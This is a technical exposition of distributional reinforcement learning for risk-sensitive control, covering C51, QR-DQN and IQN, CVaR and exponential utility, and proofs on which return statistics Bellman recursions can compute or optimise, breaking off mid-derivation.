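# Limits of Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Control

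## Return distributions, tail risk and the agents that learn them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to collect reward by trial and error. Most methods estimate how much future reward an action will bring on average. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of that reward, including how likely good and bad outcomes are and how bad the bad ones would be. The idea dates from the 1970s. It took hold in 2017, when Bellemare, Dabney and Munos built it into a neural network that outscored earlier agents on a set of Atari 2600 video games (*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*).

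Distributional reinforcement learning appeals to anyone worried about rare disasters because two actions with the same average return can carry very different risks, and an agent that learns only averages cannot tell them apart. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, notes that people already plot the learned distributions to explain an agent's behaviour, derive cautious policies from them, and monitor them as safety signals, in automated driving among other areas. All of these uses assume that the learned distribution is accurate.

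### From the average to the distribution

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state x and picks an action a. The environment then produces a reward R and a next state X′, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The return, Z, is the sum of rewards from a given point on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

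A small example, adapted from a test environment of Prasad, shows that actions with the same average reward can differ in risk. The agent walks down a corridor of two cells. In each cell it can play safe for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or gamble on a fair coin that pays 1.5 or −0.5. Both actions have a mean reward of 0.5. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the policy gambles in the last cell.

The ordinary Bellman equation relates the mean return Q at one state to the mean return at the next:

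Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)],

where A′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. In the first cell this gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, whichever action the agent picks there. The distributional Bellman equation drops the expectations:

Z(x, a) = R + γ Z(X′, A′),

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. In practice, one takes the return distribution at the next state, shrinks it by γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results over all the rewards and next states that might occur. The gamble in the last cell, worth 1.5 or −0.5, shrinks to 1.35 or −0.45. Playing safe in the first cell then yields 1.85 or 0.05, with probability one half each. Gambling there yields 2.85, 1.05, 0.85 or −0.95, with probability one quarter each. The mean is still 0.95 in both cases, but only the double gamble can end in a loss.

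For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated exact updates with this recursion converge to the true return distribution from any reasonable starting guess. Each update shrinks the distance between the estimated and true distributions, measured by the gaps between their quantiles, to at most γ times its previous value. Convergence can fail once the agent also improves its policy. In the corridor, the two actions have the same mean return, so maximising the mean does not determine which return distribution the agent ends up with. Bellemare and colleagues built a two-state example with such a tie and a tie-breaking rule that depends on the current estimate. The updates in this example alternate between two distributions forever, although the mean is correct throughout.

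The return distribution Z describes randomness in the environment and the policy, not the agent's ignorance. An agent that has hardly ever visited a state may predict a narrow distribution there and be wrong, and nothing in the definition of Z indicates the error.

### Three ways to store a distribution

Exact return distributions soon become too large to store. The number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) point out in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. Practical agents therefore keep an approximation of fixed form, and after each update a projection replaces the new distribution with the nearest one the algorithm can store. The three standard agents all modify the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to learn mean returns.

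C51, the agent of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes 51 return values in advance, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and trains the network to output a probability for each. For each observed transition, the agent finds the action with the highest mean return in the next state, takes that action's predicted distribution, and moves each value z to r + γz. The moved values almost never land on the grid, so the projection splits the probability of each between its two neighbours, with the larger share going to the closer one. For example, with a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a grid value of 2.0 moves to 2.3, which lies between 2.0 and 2.4, so a quarter of its probability goes to 2.0 and three quarters to 2.4. The mean stays at 2.3, but splitting one point into two adds a little spread that the environment does not have. The network then trains on the projected distribution with a cross-entropy loss, as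 in classification with 51 classes. The projection moves any value below −10 up to −10, so C51 represents returns of −15 and −500 identically.

QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), reverses this arrangement by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. The network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. Each output estimates one quantile, the value that the return stays at or below with a given probability, called the quantile's level. The levels are the midpoints (2i − 1)/2N for i = 1 to N, so with N = 200, the setting for Atari, the lowest level is 0.25%.

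The quantile regression loss trains these estimates. For a level τ, the loss is the absolute difference between the sampled return and the estimate, multiplied by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each sampled return above the estimate raises it by τ times the step size, and each one below lowers it by (1 − τ) times the step size. At the 5% level these multipliers are 0.05 and 0.95, so the estimate settles at the 5% quantile, where nineteen samples land above it for every one below. Evidence is scarcer further into the tail. At the 0.25% level, only one sample in 400 falls below a correct estimate. QR-DQN itself compares every stored value with every updated value from the next state, and usually smooths the loss for small errors.

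The implicit quantile network (IQN), introduced by Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, takes the quantile level τ as an extra input instead of using a fixed list of levels. It encodes τ with 64 cosine functions and multiplies the encoding into its features of the state. The output is the estimated return at that level, so one network represents the entire quantile function. Each training step draws some levels at random for the current state and others for the next state, then applies the quantile regression loss to every pair. Drawing eight levels for each state gave most of the benefit. To choose an action, IQN draws 32 levels and averages each action's estimated returns at those levels. Its accuracy is limited by the size of the network and the amount of training, and no longer by the number of stored values.

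| Agent | Fixed in advance | Learned | Loss | Standard choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 51 return values from −10 to 10 | The probability of each value | Cross-entropy with the projected update | Highest mean |
| QR-DQN | N quantile levels (200 on Atari) | The return at each level | Quantile regression | Highest mean |
| IQN | No values or levels | The return at any level given as input | Quantile regression at random levels | Highest mean, estimated from 32 levels |

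In their standard form, C51, QR-DQN and IQN all choose actions by the mean return, both when they play and when they pick the next action inside an update. Bellemare and colleagues left other uses of the distribution to future work, and the main Atari results for QR-DQN and IQN also come from agents that maximise the mean. An error in the shape of a learned distribution that doesn't change its mean therefore doesn't change the agent's actions or affect the score.

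Recent work still covers these agents. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes QR-DQN as the method that popularised quantile regression in reinforcement learning, and lists successors to IQN from as recently as 2025. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches all three.

### Putting a number on the tail

To compare risks, one has to turn a distribution into a number. A rule that does so is a statistical functional, or statistic for short. The mean is one, and so is the variance. Written out, the quantile at level α is

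q_α(Z) = the smallest s such that Pr(Z ≤ s) ≥ α.

A quantile marks where the tail begins but carries no information about how bad things get beyond it. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, fills that gap. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so for returns, higher is better. (Finance texts usually work with losses, where the sign flips and the bad tail is the upper one.) The definition that Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), use is

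CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[(s − Z)⁺] / α },

where (s − Z)⁺ is the shortfall of Z below s, or zero if there is none. The maximum occurs at s = q_α(Z). The formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who devised it for investment portfolios, and its charm is that one optimisation delivers the quantile and the CVaR together.

Consider an action with five possible returns:

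| Return | −20 | −5 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cumulative probability | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The mean is 3.8. The CVaR at 5% is the average return over the worst 0.05 of probability. The return of −20 accounts for 0.02 of this, and the remaining 0.03 comes from the return of −5, which has probability 0.08. The CVaR is therefore (0.02 × −20 + 0.03 × −5) / 0.05 = −11. The formula gives the same value, since the 5% quantile is −5, the expected shortfall below −5 is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and −5 − 0.3/0.05 = −11.

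Without splitting the outcome this way, averaging over every outcome at or below the quantile gives −8, which understates the risk. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, works through a similar case with losses, where the careless calculation gives 20 and the correct one gives 30. C51 and QR-DQN always store discrete distributions, so every CVaR calculation from them needs the same care.

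Exponential utility is another measure of risk, and it will turn out to have special properties in recursions. It is

U_λ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)].

Exponential utility is risk-averse when λ is negative and risk-seeking when λ is positive, and it approaches the mean as λ goes to 0. For a normally distributed return with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ + λσ²/2, so a negative λ penalizes variance. With λ = −0.1, the five-outcome action scores about 1.5, compared with its mean of 3.8. CVaR ignores everything above the worst fraction α, whereas exponential utility counts every outcome and, when λ is negative, gives worse ones exponentially more weight.

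### Static and dynamic CVaR

A sequence of decisions adds a complication: when does one apply the risk measure? Static CVaR applies it once, to the total return from the start of the episode. Dynamic CVaR applies it again at every step, to the reward plus the discounted dynamic CVaR of the next state:

D(x, a) = CVaR_α[ R + γ D(X′, A′) ].

Static and dynamic CVaR can differ widely. Take the double gamble in the corridor at α = 0.5. Its four equally likely returns are −0.95, 0.85, 1.05 and 2.85, and the static CVaR is the average of the worse two, −0.05. Dynamic CVaR is calculated backwards from the last cell, where the worse half of the gamble is −0.5, and that value is then treated as certain. The worse half of the first gamble then gives −0.5 + 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.95. This is the worst of the four returns, because taking the worse half at both steps leaves only the worst quarter of the outcomes.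 Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic; Lim and Malik give an example and call the measure hard to interpret.

Dynamic CVaR is more convenient to work with. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that dynamic measures are consistent over time and have Bellman equations, while static ones are often easier to understand. People who want protection against a ruinous episode, such as a trading account being wiped out by the end of the day, usually mean static CVaR. But the best policy for static CVaR may depend on the past, because a gamble that would be reckless after a bad start can be reasonable once the agent has collected a large reward. The usual remedy is state augmentation, which adds the reward collected so far, or the amount still needed, to the state the policy uses. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator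 on L-infinity* (2026) credits this approach to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, and adds that most methods still search only among policies that depend on the current state alone, which is not enough for static CVaR in general.

### The CVaR-greedy rule

Once an agent has a return distribution for each action, the obvious way to make it cautious is to rank actions by CVaR instead of the mean. In state x, this CVaR-greedy rule chooses the action a whose learned distribution Z(x, a) has the highest CVaR_α. In the last cell of the corridor, with α = 0.5, the safe action has a CVaR of 0.5 and the gamble has a CVaR of −0.5, so the rule chooses the safe action even though the two means are equal.

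Choosing actions by CVaR instead of the average return takes a line or two of code. With QR-DQN, one averages the lowest αN values, which means the lowest ten when N = 200 and α = 0.05. With C51, one adds up probability from the bottom of the grid until it reaches α, counting only part of the last value's probability if needed, as in the hand calculation. IQN is the easiest to change. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues draw the random levels from between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1, so the ordinary average estimates the CVaR. They also apply the rule inside the training update, so the agent learns the return distributions of a policy that keeps choosing by CVaR.

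The approach spread quickly. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes earlier work on robot grasping and simulated control that derives risk-sensitive policies from learned distributions, and trains a single navigation policy that can adapt to many risk measures. However, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) observes that the IQN paper did not address the theoretical properties of the policies its method produces, and Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues listed convergence under such rules as an open problem. The rule uses only the future return from the current state and ignores the return already collected. Lim and Malik later proved that it can miss the best policy for both static and dynamic CVaR.

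The first trial of the rule on Atari measured average scores, so it did not test protection against bad outcomes either. Among the six games tested, an IQN agent using CVaR at the 10% level scored clearly higher than the standard agent on Asterix and Assault, and somewhat lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues suggested that caution may keep the player alive longer, which earns more points in many games.

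### What would have to be true

Whether such an agent actually protects against tail risk depends on the answers to four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

The mean return at a state follows exactly from the rewards and the mean returns at the next states, but it is not obvious that a quantile or a CVaR can be computed recursively in the same way. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) examines which statistics Bellman updates can learn exactly, a question that can be settled by proof without training a network.

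Marthe and colleagues distinguish computing the risk of a given policy from finding the policy with the least risk. The distinction matters because choosing the best action at each state, working backwards from the end, is guaranteed to maximise the mean return, but not necessarily other objectives. For those, the guarantee needs its own proof, even when the return distribution at every state is known exactly.

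The learned tail can be inaccurate even when every stored value is correct. Suppose QR-DQN represented the five-outcome action's return distribution with only ten values, each at its correct quantile. The lowest level would be 5%, where the quantile is −5, so the ten values would omit the return of −20. The stored mean would be 4.1, close to the true 3.8, but the CVaR at 5% would be −5 instead of −11. A trained network adds errors of its own, and measuring them requires a comparison with returns from the real or simulated environment.

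C51, QR-DQN and IQN became known for their high average scores, achieved with policies that maximise the mean return. Those scores are good evidence that the agents estimate the tails well only if the agents scored highly because their distributions were accurate, and not because learning a distribution helps a neural network in some other way.

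## Proofs on evaluation: which statistics of the return a recursion can compute

The mean return has a recursion of its own, so an agent can learn it without storing a distribution. The 5% quantile, the CVaR and the probability that the return ends below a given limit have no such recursion, even when the policy is fixed.

### Bellman closedness

Rowland and colleagues call a set of statistics s₁, …, s_K Bellman closed if one can calculate their values at any state and action from the reward R, the discount factor γ, and the values of the same K statistics at the next state and action. The same formula has to work in every Markov decision process. The mean is Bellman closed on its own, and its formula is the ordinary Bellman equation.

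If a set of statistics is not closed, two environments can have the same rewards, transition probabilities and stored statistics at the next states, but different true statistics at the current state. An algorithm that uses only this information gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong in at least one. More training, a larger network or perfect knowledge of the transitions won't fix this.

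### Moments

The k-th moment of the return is E[Zᵏ], written M_k below. To find a recursion for the second moment, square Z = R + γZ′, where Z′ is the return from the next state on:

Z² = R² + 2γRZ′ + γ²Z′².

Then take expectations. Given the next state and action, Z′ no longer depends on the reward just received, so its mean can replace it in the middle term:

M₂(x, a) = E[R² + 2γR M₁(X′, A′) + γ² M₂(X′, A′)].

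In the two-cell corridor, the gamble in the last cell pays 1.5 or −0.5, so M₁ = 0.5 and M₂ = 1.25. For a gamble in the first cell, the recursion gives M₂ = 1.25 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.25 = 2.7125. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.95², leaves a variance of 1.81. Playing safe in the first cell gives a variance of 0.81. The recursion therefore distinguishes two actions with equal means, without listing the possible returns.

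The second moment is not closed on its own, because its recursion also requires the mean. For example, a state that always yields 1 and a state that always yields −1 both have a second moment of 1. If a reward of 1 comes first, without discounting, the totals are 2 and 0, so the second moments are 4 and 0. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance is not closed on its own either. If a fair coin leads either to a state that yields 0 or 2 with equal probability, or to one that yields k or k + 2 with equal probability, both states have variance 1 whatever k is. But the variance before the coin toss is 1 + k²/4, which is 1 for k = 0 and 26 for k = 10. The mean and variance are closed together, a result that Rowland and colleagues trace to Sobel in 1982.

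Higher moments work the same way. Expanding (R + γZ′)ᵏ with the binomial theorem gives

M_k(x, a) = E[ Σ C(k, m) Rᵐ γ^(k−m) M_(k−m)(X′, A′) ],

where m runs from 0 to k, C(k, m) is the binomial coefficient and M₀ = 1. Only moments of order k or lower appear on the right, so the first K moments form a closed set for every K.

Knowing the moments exactly still leaves the tail uncertain. The five-outcome action of the previous section has a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of about 5.65. Among all distributions with that mean and standard deviation, the lowest possible CVaR at 5% is 3.8 − 5.65 × √19, or about −20.8, which is below the worst return the action can produce. Assuming a normal distribution gives −7.9. The true value is −11, so the lower bound is too loose to be much use and the normal approximation understates the risk. Further moments narrow the range, but distributions can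 share any finite number of moments and still have different quantiles.

### The 2019 theorem

Statistics of the form E[h(Z)], for some fixed function h, might be called expectation-type statistics. They include moments, the probability of a return below −10, and the average shortfall below −10. For the probability, h equals 1 below −10 and 0 elsewhere.

Rowland and colleagues proved that, with discounting, a finite set of expectation-type statistics is closed only if its linear combinations, including a constant term, are the same as those of the moments up to some order. For example, storing E[Z² − 4Z] and E[Z] gives the same information as storing the first two moments. The probability of a return below −10 is not a linear combination of moments, so no finite closed set of expectation-type statistics contains it.

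The proof begins with a single step that pays a certain reward r. If h₁, …, h_K define a closed set, then E[h_k(r + γZ)] must be some function of r, γ and the stored values E[h₁(Z)], …, E[h_K(Z)]. Now let a coin choose between two distributions for Z. Every expectation involved becomes the weighted average of its values under the two distributions. The unknown function therefore turns averages of inputs into averages of outputs, which makes it affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

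E[h_k(r + γZ)] = a₀ + a₁E[h₁(Z)] + … + a_K E[h_K(Z)].

The weights may depend on r and γ but not on the distribution of Z.

Since this holds for every distribution, it holds when Z is a fixed number x, and the expectations disappear:

h_k(r + γx) = a₀ + a₁h₁(x) + … + a_K h_K(x).

So every shifted copy of h_k is a linear combination of the same K functions and a constant, which means that all the copies lie in a space of at most K + 1 dimensions. The step function for "below −10" fails this condition, because shifting it produces steps at every point of the line, and no finite list of functions can generate them all.

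Powers and exponentials stay in a finite-dimensional space when shifted. For example, (x + r)² = x² + 2rx + r² uses only x², x and a constant, and shifting exp(λx) just multiplies it by exp(λr). Engert (1970), in *Finite Dimensional Translation Invariant Subspaces*, proved that every function in such a space is a sum of polynomials times exponentials. The exponents can be complex, so sines and cosines count. Mathematicians already knew the result for continuous functions, and Engert extended it to measurable ones. The extension matters here because a loss probability is the expected value of a function that jumps. In outline, the shifts commute, so a suitable basis turns all of them into triangular matrices. A function that every shift only rescales must be an exponential, and dividing that exponential out leaves polynomials.

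Discounting rules out the exponentials. Replacing x by γx turns exp(λx) into exp(γλx), which has a different rate, and further steps give the rates γ²λ, γ³λ, and so on without end. Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent, so a finite set of statistics can span them all only if λ = 0. Powers are still allowed, because (γx)^ℓ = γ^ℓ x^ℓ is a multiple of x^ℓ. A space that contains a polynomial of degree L and all its shifts also contains every lower power, so the remaining statistics are all the moments up to order L.

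### Without discounting

When γ = 1 the rates no longer drift and the exponentials come back. For an episode of fixed length, Marthe and colleagues derived the recursion for the whole family E[Z^ℓ exp(λZ)] with ℓ from 0 to L. Its simplest member obeys

E[exp(λZ)] = E[exp(λR) × W(X′, A′)],

where W is the same statistic at the next state and action. Multiplication has taken the place of addition. With λ = −1, each gamble in an undiscounted corridor contributes a factor of about 0.936, so two gambles give 0.876. The exponential utility of the pair is −log 0.876, or 0.13, compared with a mean of 1. The same recursion makes exponential utility a natural candidate for an objective to optimise.

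With discounting, a recursion can still compute an exponential statistic if it uses the rate λ at the start, γλ one step later, γ²λ after that, and so on. This works for a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't make the statistic closed, since each step uses a different statistic.

Marthe and colleagues point out that ordinary dynamic programming can compute all of these statistics, so nobody needs a distributional agent for them. The learned distribution is appealing for quantiles, CVaR and similar measures, which are harder to compute.

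### Quantiles and CVaR

The 2019 theorem does not cover quantiles, because a quantile is not the expectation of a fixed function. A small example shows that the median is not closed. From the current state, the agent moves to x₁ with probability 0.6 or to x₂ with probability 0.4, with no immediate reward or discounting. State x₂ always yields 4.

| Return at x₁ | Median at x₁ | Median at x₂ | Return at the current state | Median at the current state |
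|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 (60%), 4 (40%) | 0 |
| 0 (60%) or 10 (40%) | 0 | 4 | 0 (36%), 4 (40%), 10 (24%) | 4 |

The medians at x₁ and x₂ and the transition probabilities are the same in both rows, but the correct answers are 0 and 4, so no formula based only on these inputs can give both.

Tail statistics have the same problem: the 5% quantile and the CVaR at 5% are not closed, even when stored together. Let a fair coin lead to x₁ or x₂, where x₂ always yields 0. Suppose first that x₁ always yields −10, and then that it yields −10 with probability 0.06 and 5 otherwise. In both cases, x₁ has a 5% quantile of −10 and a CVaR at 5% of −10. Before the coin toss, however, the quantile and the CVaR are both −10 in the first case, while in the second the quantile is 0 and the CVaR is −6. The coin toss halves the probability of each outcome from x₁, so the 5% tail before the toss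 depends on the worst 10% of outcomes from x₁, which the two stored numbers do not determine.

Storing more quantiles does not solve this problem. Rowland and colleagues give a counterexample for any number K of evenly spaced levels. A fair coin toss leads to one of two states, whose returns are uniform on [0, 1] and on [1/K, 1 + 1/K]. They replace each uniform distribution with K equally likely points at its stored quantiles, which leaves the stored values unchanged. Before the toss, the lowest quantile of the return is γ/K with the uniform returns and γ/(2K) with the points. (Rowland and colleagues print 3γ/(2K), the other end of a flat stretch in the distribution function; either value differs from γ/K.) Because the same stored values lead to different results, no update function, linear or not, can be correct in both cases. Cho and colleagues are therefore wrong to reject the counterexample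 on the ground that it presupposes a linear update.

Cho and colleagues argue that adding finitely many other statistics cannot help, although adding the mean helped with the variance. Their idea is easiest to see for the median. Let Y be the return at some state, with values between 0 and 1. Suppose a fair coin toss leads either to that state or to another, whose return is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The median return before the toss is then the quantile of Y at level 1 − p, so varying p gives every quantile of Y. A set of statistics that always gave the right median would therefore have to determine the entire distribution of Y, which no finite set can do.

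That last step also requires the statistics to vary continuously with the distribution, at least among distributions whose density is positive everywhere from 0 to 1, a condition Cho and colleagues leave out. Without it, a single real number could encode a whole distribution in its digits. Moments, quantiles and CVaR all meet this condition, although quantiles can jump when the distribution has gaps. Under the same condition, the construction also excludes CVaR. At the 50% level, the CVaR before the coin toss is the area under Y's quantile function up to level 1 − p, and those areas again determine the distribution. The same argument works for lower levels if the coin is biased.

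### Why C51's statistics fail too

Rowland and colleagues showed that the probabilities C51 stores on a grid amount to a list of statistics. For each pair of neighbouring grid values, C51 in effect stores the expectation of a function that equals 1 below the pair, 0 above it, and falls linearly in between. This expectation is a smoothed version of the probability that the return lies below that part of the grid. These are expectation-type statistics whose functions are not polynomials, so by the 2019 theorem the set is not closed.

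The failure is easy to reproduce by hand with the grid points 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8. C51 stores a certain return of 2.2 and an even chance of 2.0 or 2.4 as the same distribution, because the projection splits 2.2 equally between its neighbours. After a reward of 0.2 is added without discounting, the certain return becomes 2.4, which is on the grid. The gamble becomes 2.2 or 2.6, which the grid stores as 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The original stored distribution doesn't determine which result is correct. C51 always treats the return as the gamble, so the spread that the projection adds builds up over successive updates.

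### Extremes, and learning from samples

Some statistics that are not expectations are closed. Cho and colleagues give the maximum and minimum as examples. The lowest possible return at a state is the lowest value of r + γ × (the minimum at the next state) over all rewards and next states that can occur together. In the corridor with two gambles this gives −0.95, the correct value. So a recursion can compute the worst case exactly. But the minimum ignores probability, so a disaster with a chance of one in a billion counts as much as one with a chance of one in two. Computing it also requires knowing every possible transition, and a learning agent knows only those it has observed.

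For this reason, Cho and colleagues add a second requirement, Bellman unbiasedness. Suppose the agent samples k next states and, for each one, has the statistics of the reward plus the discounted return from that state. The set of statistics is Bellman unbiased if some formula combines these k groups of values into an estimate whose expected value equals the true statistics at the current state. For the mean, the formula is a simple average.

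The variance needs at least two draws. If the next state yields 0 or 10 with equal probability, the true variance is 25, but each next state on its own has variance 0. With two draws, the agent sees one of each half the time. Their sample variance is then 50, and it is 0 otherwise, which averages to 25. (This is the sample variance that divides by k − 1. The formula that Cho and colleagues print divides by k, and would average 12.5 here.)

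No function of k sampled returns has the minimum return as its average for every return distribution. Suppose the next state yields −100 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The average of any function of k draws is then a polynomial in ε, so it changes smoothly as ε shrinks to zero. The minimum is −100 for every positive ε and jumps to 0 at ε = 0. The 5% quantile jumps at ε = 5%, and the 5% CVaR has a corner there, so neither is a polynomial in ε.

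| Statistics stored | Closed with discounting | Closed without discounting | Bellman unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| First K moments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean and variance | Yes | Yes | Yes, from two draws on |
| E[exp(λZ)] for one nonzero λ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum or maximum | Yes | Yes | No |
| C51's statistics | No | No | Yes |
| Quantiles or CVaR | No | No | No |

Cho and colleagues conclude that, with discounting, moments are the only finite sets of statistics that meet both requirements, even when nonlinear statistics are allowed. Their proof does not quite establish this, because it treats every unbiased statistic as affine in the distribution, which the variance is not. As worded, the theorem would also exclude the pair of mean and variance, which the same paper counts as meeting both requirements. Some other nonlinear set that is not just a rewriting of moments could still meet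 them.

In practice, unbiasedness probably matters less than closedness for learning quantiles. Quantile regression takes many small steps, and Rowland and colleagues note that each step's direction is correct on average even though it comes from a single sampled transition. Sampling noise can therefore average out over time, but the error from missing information remains. Cho and colleagues do need unbiasedness, for a learning algorithm that stores moments and has a bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best policy's mean return. Over K episodes, the regret grows roughly like √K. The algorithm still chooses actions by their estimated mean plus an exploration bonus, so the bound guarantees nothing about the tail of the return.

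### What non-closure leaves possible

The usual solution is to approximate. Rowland and colleagues describe this as imputation, which constructs a full distribution that has the stored statistics, applies the exact Bellman update to it, and computes the new statistics from the result. QR-DQN constructs a distribution in which its N stored values are equally likely. If the median were the only stored value, this distribution would put all its probability on the median. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the estimate would be 0 in both rows of the table, which is correct for only one of them.

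The made-up distribution has to match the stored statistics, or the learned distributions can be badly wrong. Rowland and colleagues tested this with expectiles, which resemble quantiles but come from an asymmetric squared error instead of an asymmetric absolute error. When they treated stored expectiles as possible returns, the learned distributions shrank at every update until almost no spread was left, so an agent relying on them would detect almost no risk. In a chain of 15 states, where each forward move had a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the start, the error grew with the distance to the goal. Solving for a distribution that had those expectiles kept the error low. QR-DQN has a milder form of this problem because it uses a smoothed loss, so its stored values are not exactly quantiles. Solving for a matching distribution greatly reduced that error on the same chain too.

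Losing information about the tail can also distort the estimated mean. Rowland and colleagues built a five-state example with two actions. One leads to an exponentially distributed reward with a mean of 1 and a long tail of gains. The other leads to a mirror image of that distribution, with a maximum of 1.85, a mean of 0.85 and a long tail of losses. An agent that stores three quantiles, for example, estimates the means as 0.89 and 0.96, because the quantiles miss most of both tails. It therefore prefers the second action, despite its lower true mean and unbounded losses. C51 makes the same mistake on a grid of 0, 1 and 2, which cuts off both tails.

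Storing more values can make the average error across the statistics arbitrarily small, but Rowland and colleagues also show that one can't in general keep every individual error small, so a small average error doesn't guarantee an accurate lowest quantile. Another approach keeps expectation-type statistics but satisfies the affine formula from the 2019 proof only approximately. In *Distributional Bellman Operators over Mean Embeddings*, Wenliang, Delétang and colleagues (2023) choose a list of functions h and fit the weights that best reproduce each shifted function. Each update then uses simple linear algebra and doesn't require constructing a distribution.

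Anyone who needs exact tail probabilities can instead use state augmentation. To find the probability that the total return falls below 0, the augmented state includes the amount still needed to reach 0, updated after each reward. That probability is then the mean of a final reward that is 1 if the return falls below 0 and 0 otherwise, and the mean is closed. In the corridor with two gambles, a first payoff of 1.5 makes a loss impossible, and a first payoff of −0.5 leaves an even chance of one, so the probability is one quarter. Repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives the whole distribution, and with it any quantile or CVaR. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a similar quantity, called stock, for the harder task of choosing actions. Augmentation makes the problem larger, because each original state needs a separate version for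 every amount the agent might still need.

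## Proofs on control: which objectives backward induction can optimise

An exact recursion for a policy's risk does not guarantee a step-by-step way to find the policy with the least risk. Suppose the objective is to minimise the average squared difference between the total return Z and a target of 20, E[(20 − Z)²]. This equals 400 − 40E[Z] + E[Z²], so it depends only on the first two moments, which are Bellman closed. A recursion can therefore compute it exactly for any fixed policy.

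Backward induction is the usual way to go from evaluating policies to choosing one. It picks the best action at the last step, fixes that choice, and moves back one step at a time. For some objectives, this gives the wrong policy even when every value is computed exactly. Suppose the objective is to minimise the expected squared difference between the undiscounted return and a target of 20. The agent collects a certain reward of 10, then chooses between a sure 4 and an equal chance of 0 or 10. Counting only the reward from the choice onward, the sure 4 has a squared error of 16² = 256 and the gamble has an expected squared error of (20² + 10²)/2 = 250, so backward induction picks the gamble. When the first reward is included, the gamble gives a total of 10 or 20, with an expected squared error of 50, while the sure 4 gives a total of 14, with a squared error of only 36.

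This cannot happen with the mean, because raising the mean return at a later state can never lower it at an earlier one.

### The theorem on Bellman optimizable objectives

Marthe and colleagues worked out which other objectives have this guarantee for episodes of fixed length without discounting. They considered an idealised distributional algorithm that stores every return distribution in full, so that approximation could not be the cause of a failure. Working backwards, the algorithm computes each action's return distribution, given the choices already made for later states, and keeps the action with the highest value of the objective. An objective is Bellman optimizable if this algorithm achieves the highest possible value at every state of every decision process.

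The mean and the exponential utilities are provably the only Bellman optimizable objectives that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance. An increasing function of either counts as the same objective because it ranks policies the same way. The Wasserstein distance between two return distributions is the average gap between their quantiles, and an objective is continuous if small changes in the distribution have small effects on its value. CVaR changes by at most 1/α times the Wasserstein distance, so it is continuous and the theorem excludes it. The theorem already assumes exact return distributions, so a finer representation or longer training can't restore the guarantee that backward induction optimises CVaR.

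The proof starts from two properties that every Bellman optimizable objective must have. Independence means that if distribution A scores at least as high as B, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third distribution. Translation means that adding the same constant to both doesn't change their order. Backward induction fails without independence in a process where chance leads either to a choice between A and B or to the third distribution, and without translation in one where a guaranteed reward comes before the choice.

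CVaR does not satisfy independence. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and that with probability 0.5 the agent receives 20 and the episode ends. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10.

| Action | CVaR at the choice | Return from the start | CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 1 | 1 | 1 (50%), 20 (50%) | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | 0 (25%), 10 (25%), 20 (50%) | 5 |

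At the choice, the worse half of the gamble is the 0, so backward induction picks the sure 1. Measured from the start, the 20 fills the better half of the outcomes, so the worse half is the entire gamble, which averages 5. Backward induction therefore gets a static CVaR of 1 when 5 was available. The better policy needs no memory, since it gambles whenever it reaches the choice.

CVaR lacks independence but has the translation property, because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the CVaR. The squared miss has independence, because its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the parts. It lacks the translation property, which is why the certain reward of 10 reversed the ranking.

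### From the two properties to the exponential

The expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that a continuous objective with the independence property must rank distributions by E[f(Z)] for some function f. It remains only to find the functions f for which this ranking also has the translation property.

For a fair gamble on 0 or h, let φ(h) be the sure amount with the same expected utility. By translation, the gamble and the sure amount must remain equally good after one adds any x to both:

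(f(x) + f(x + h))/2 = f(x + φ(h)).

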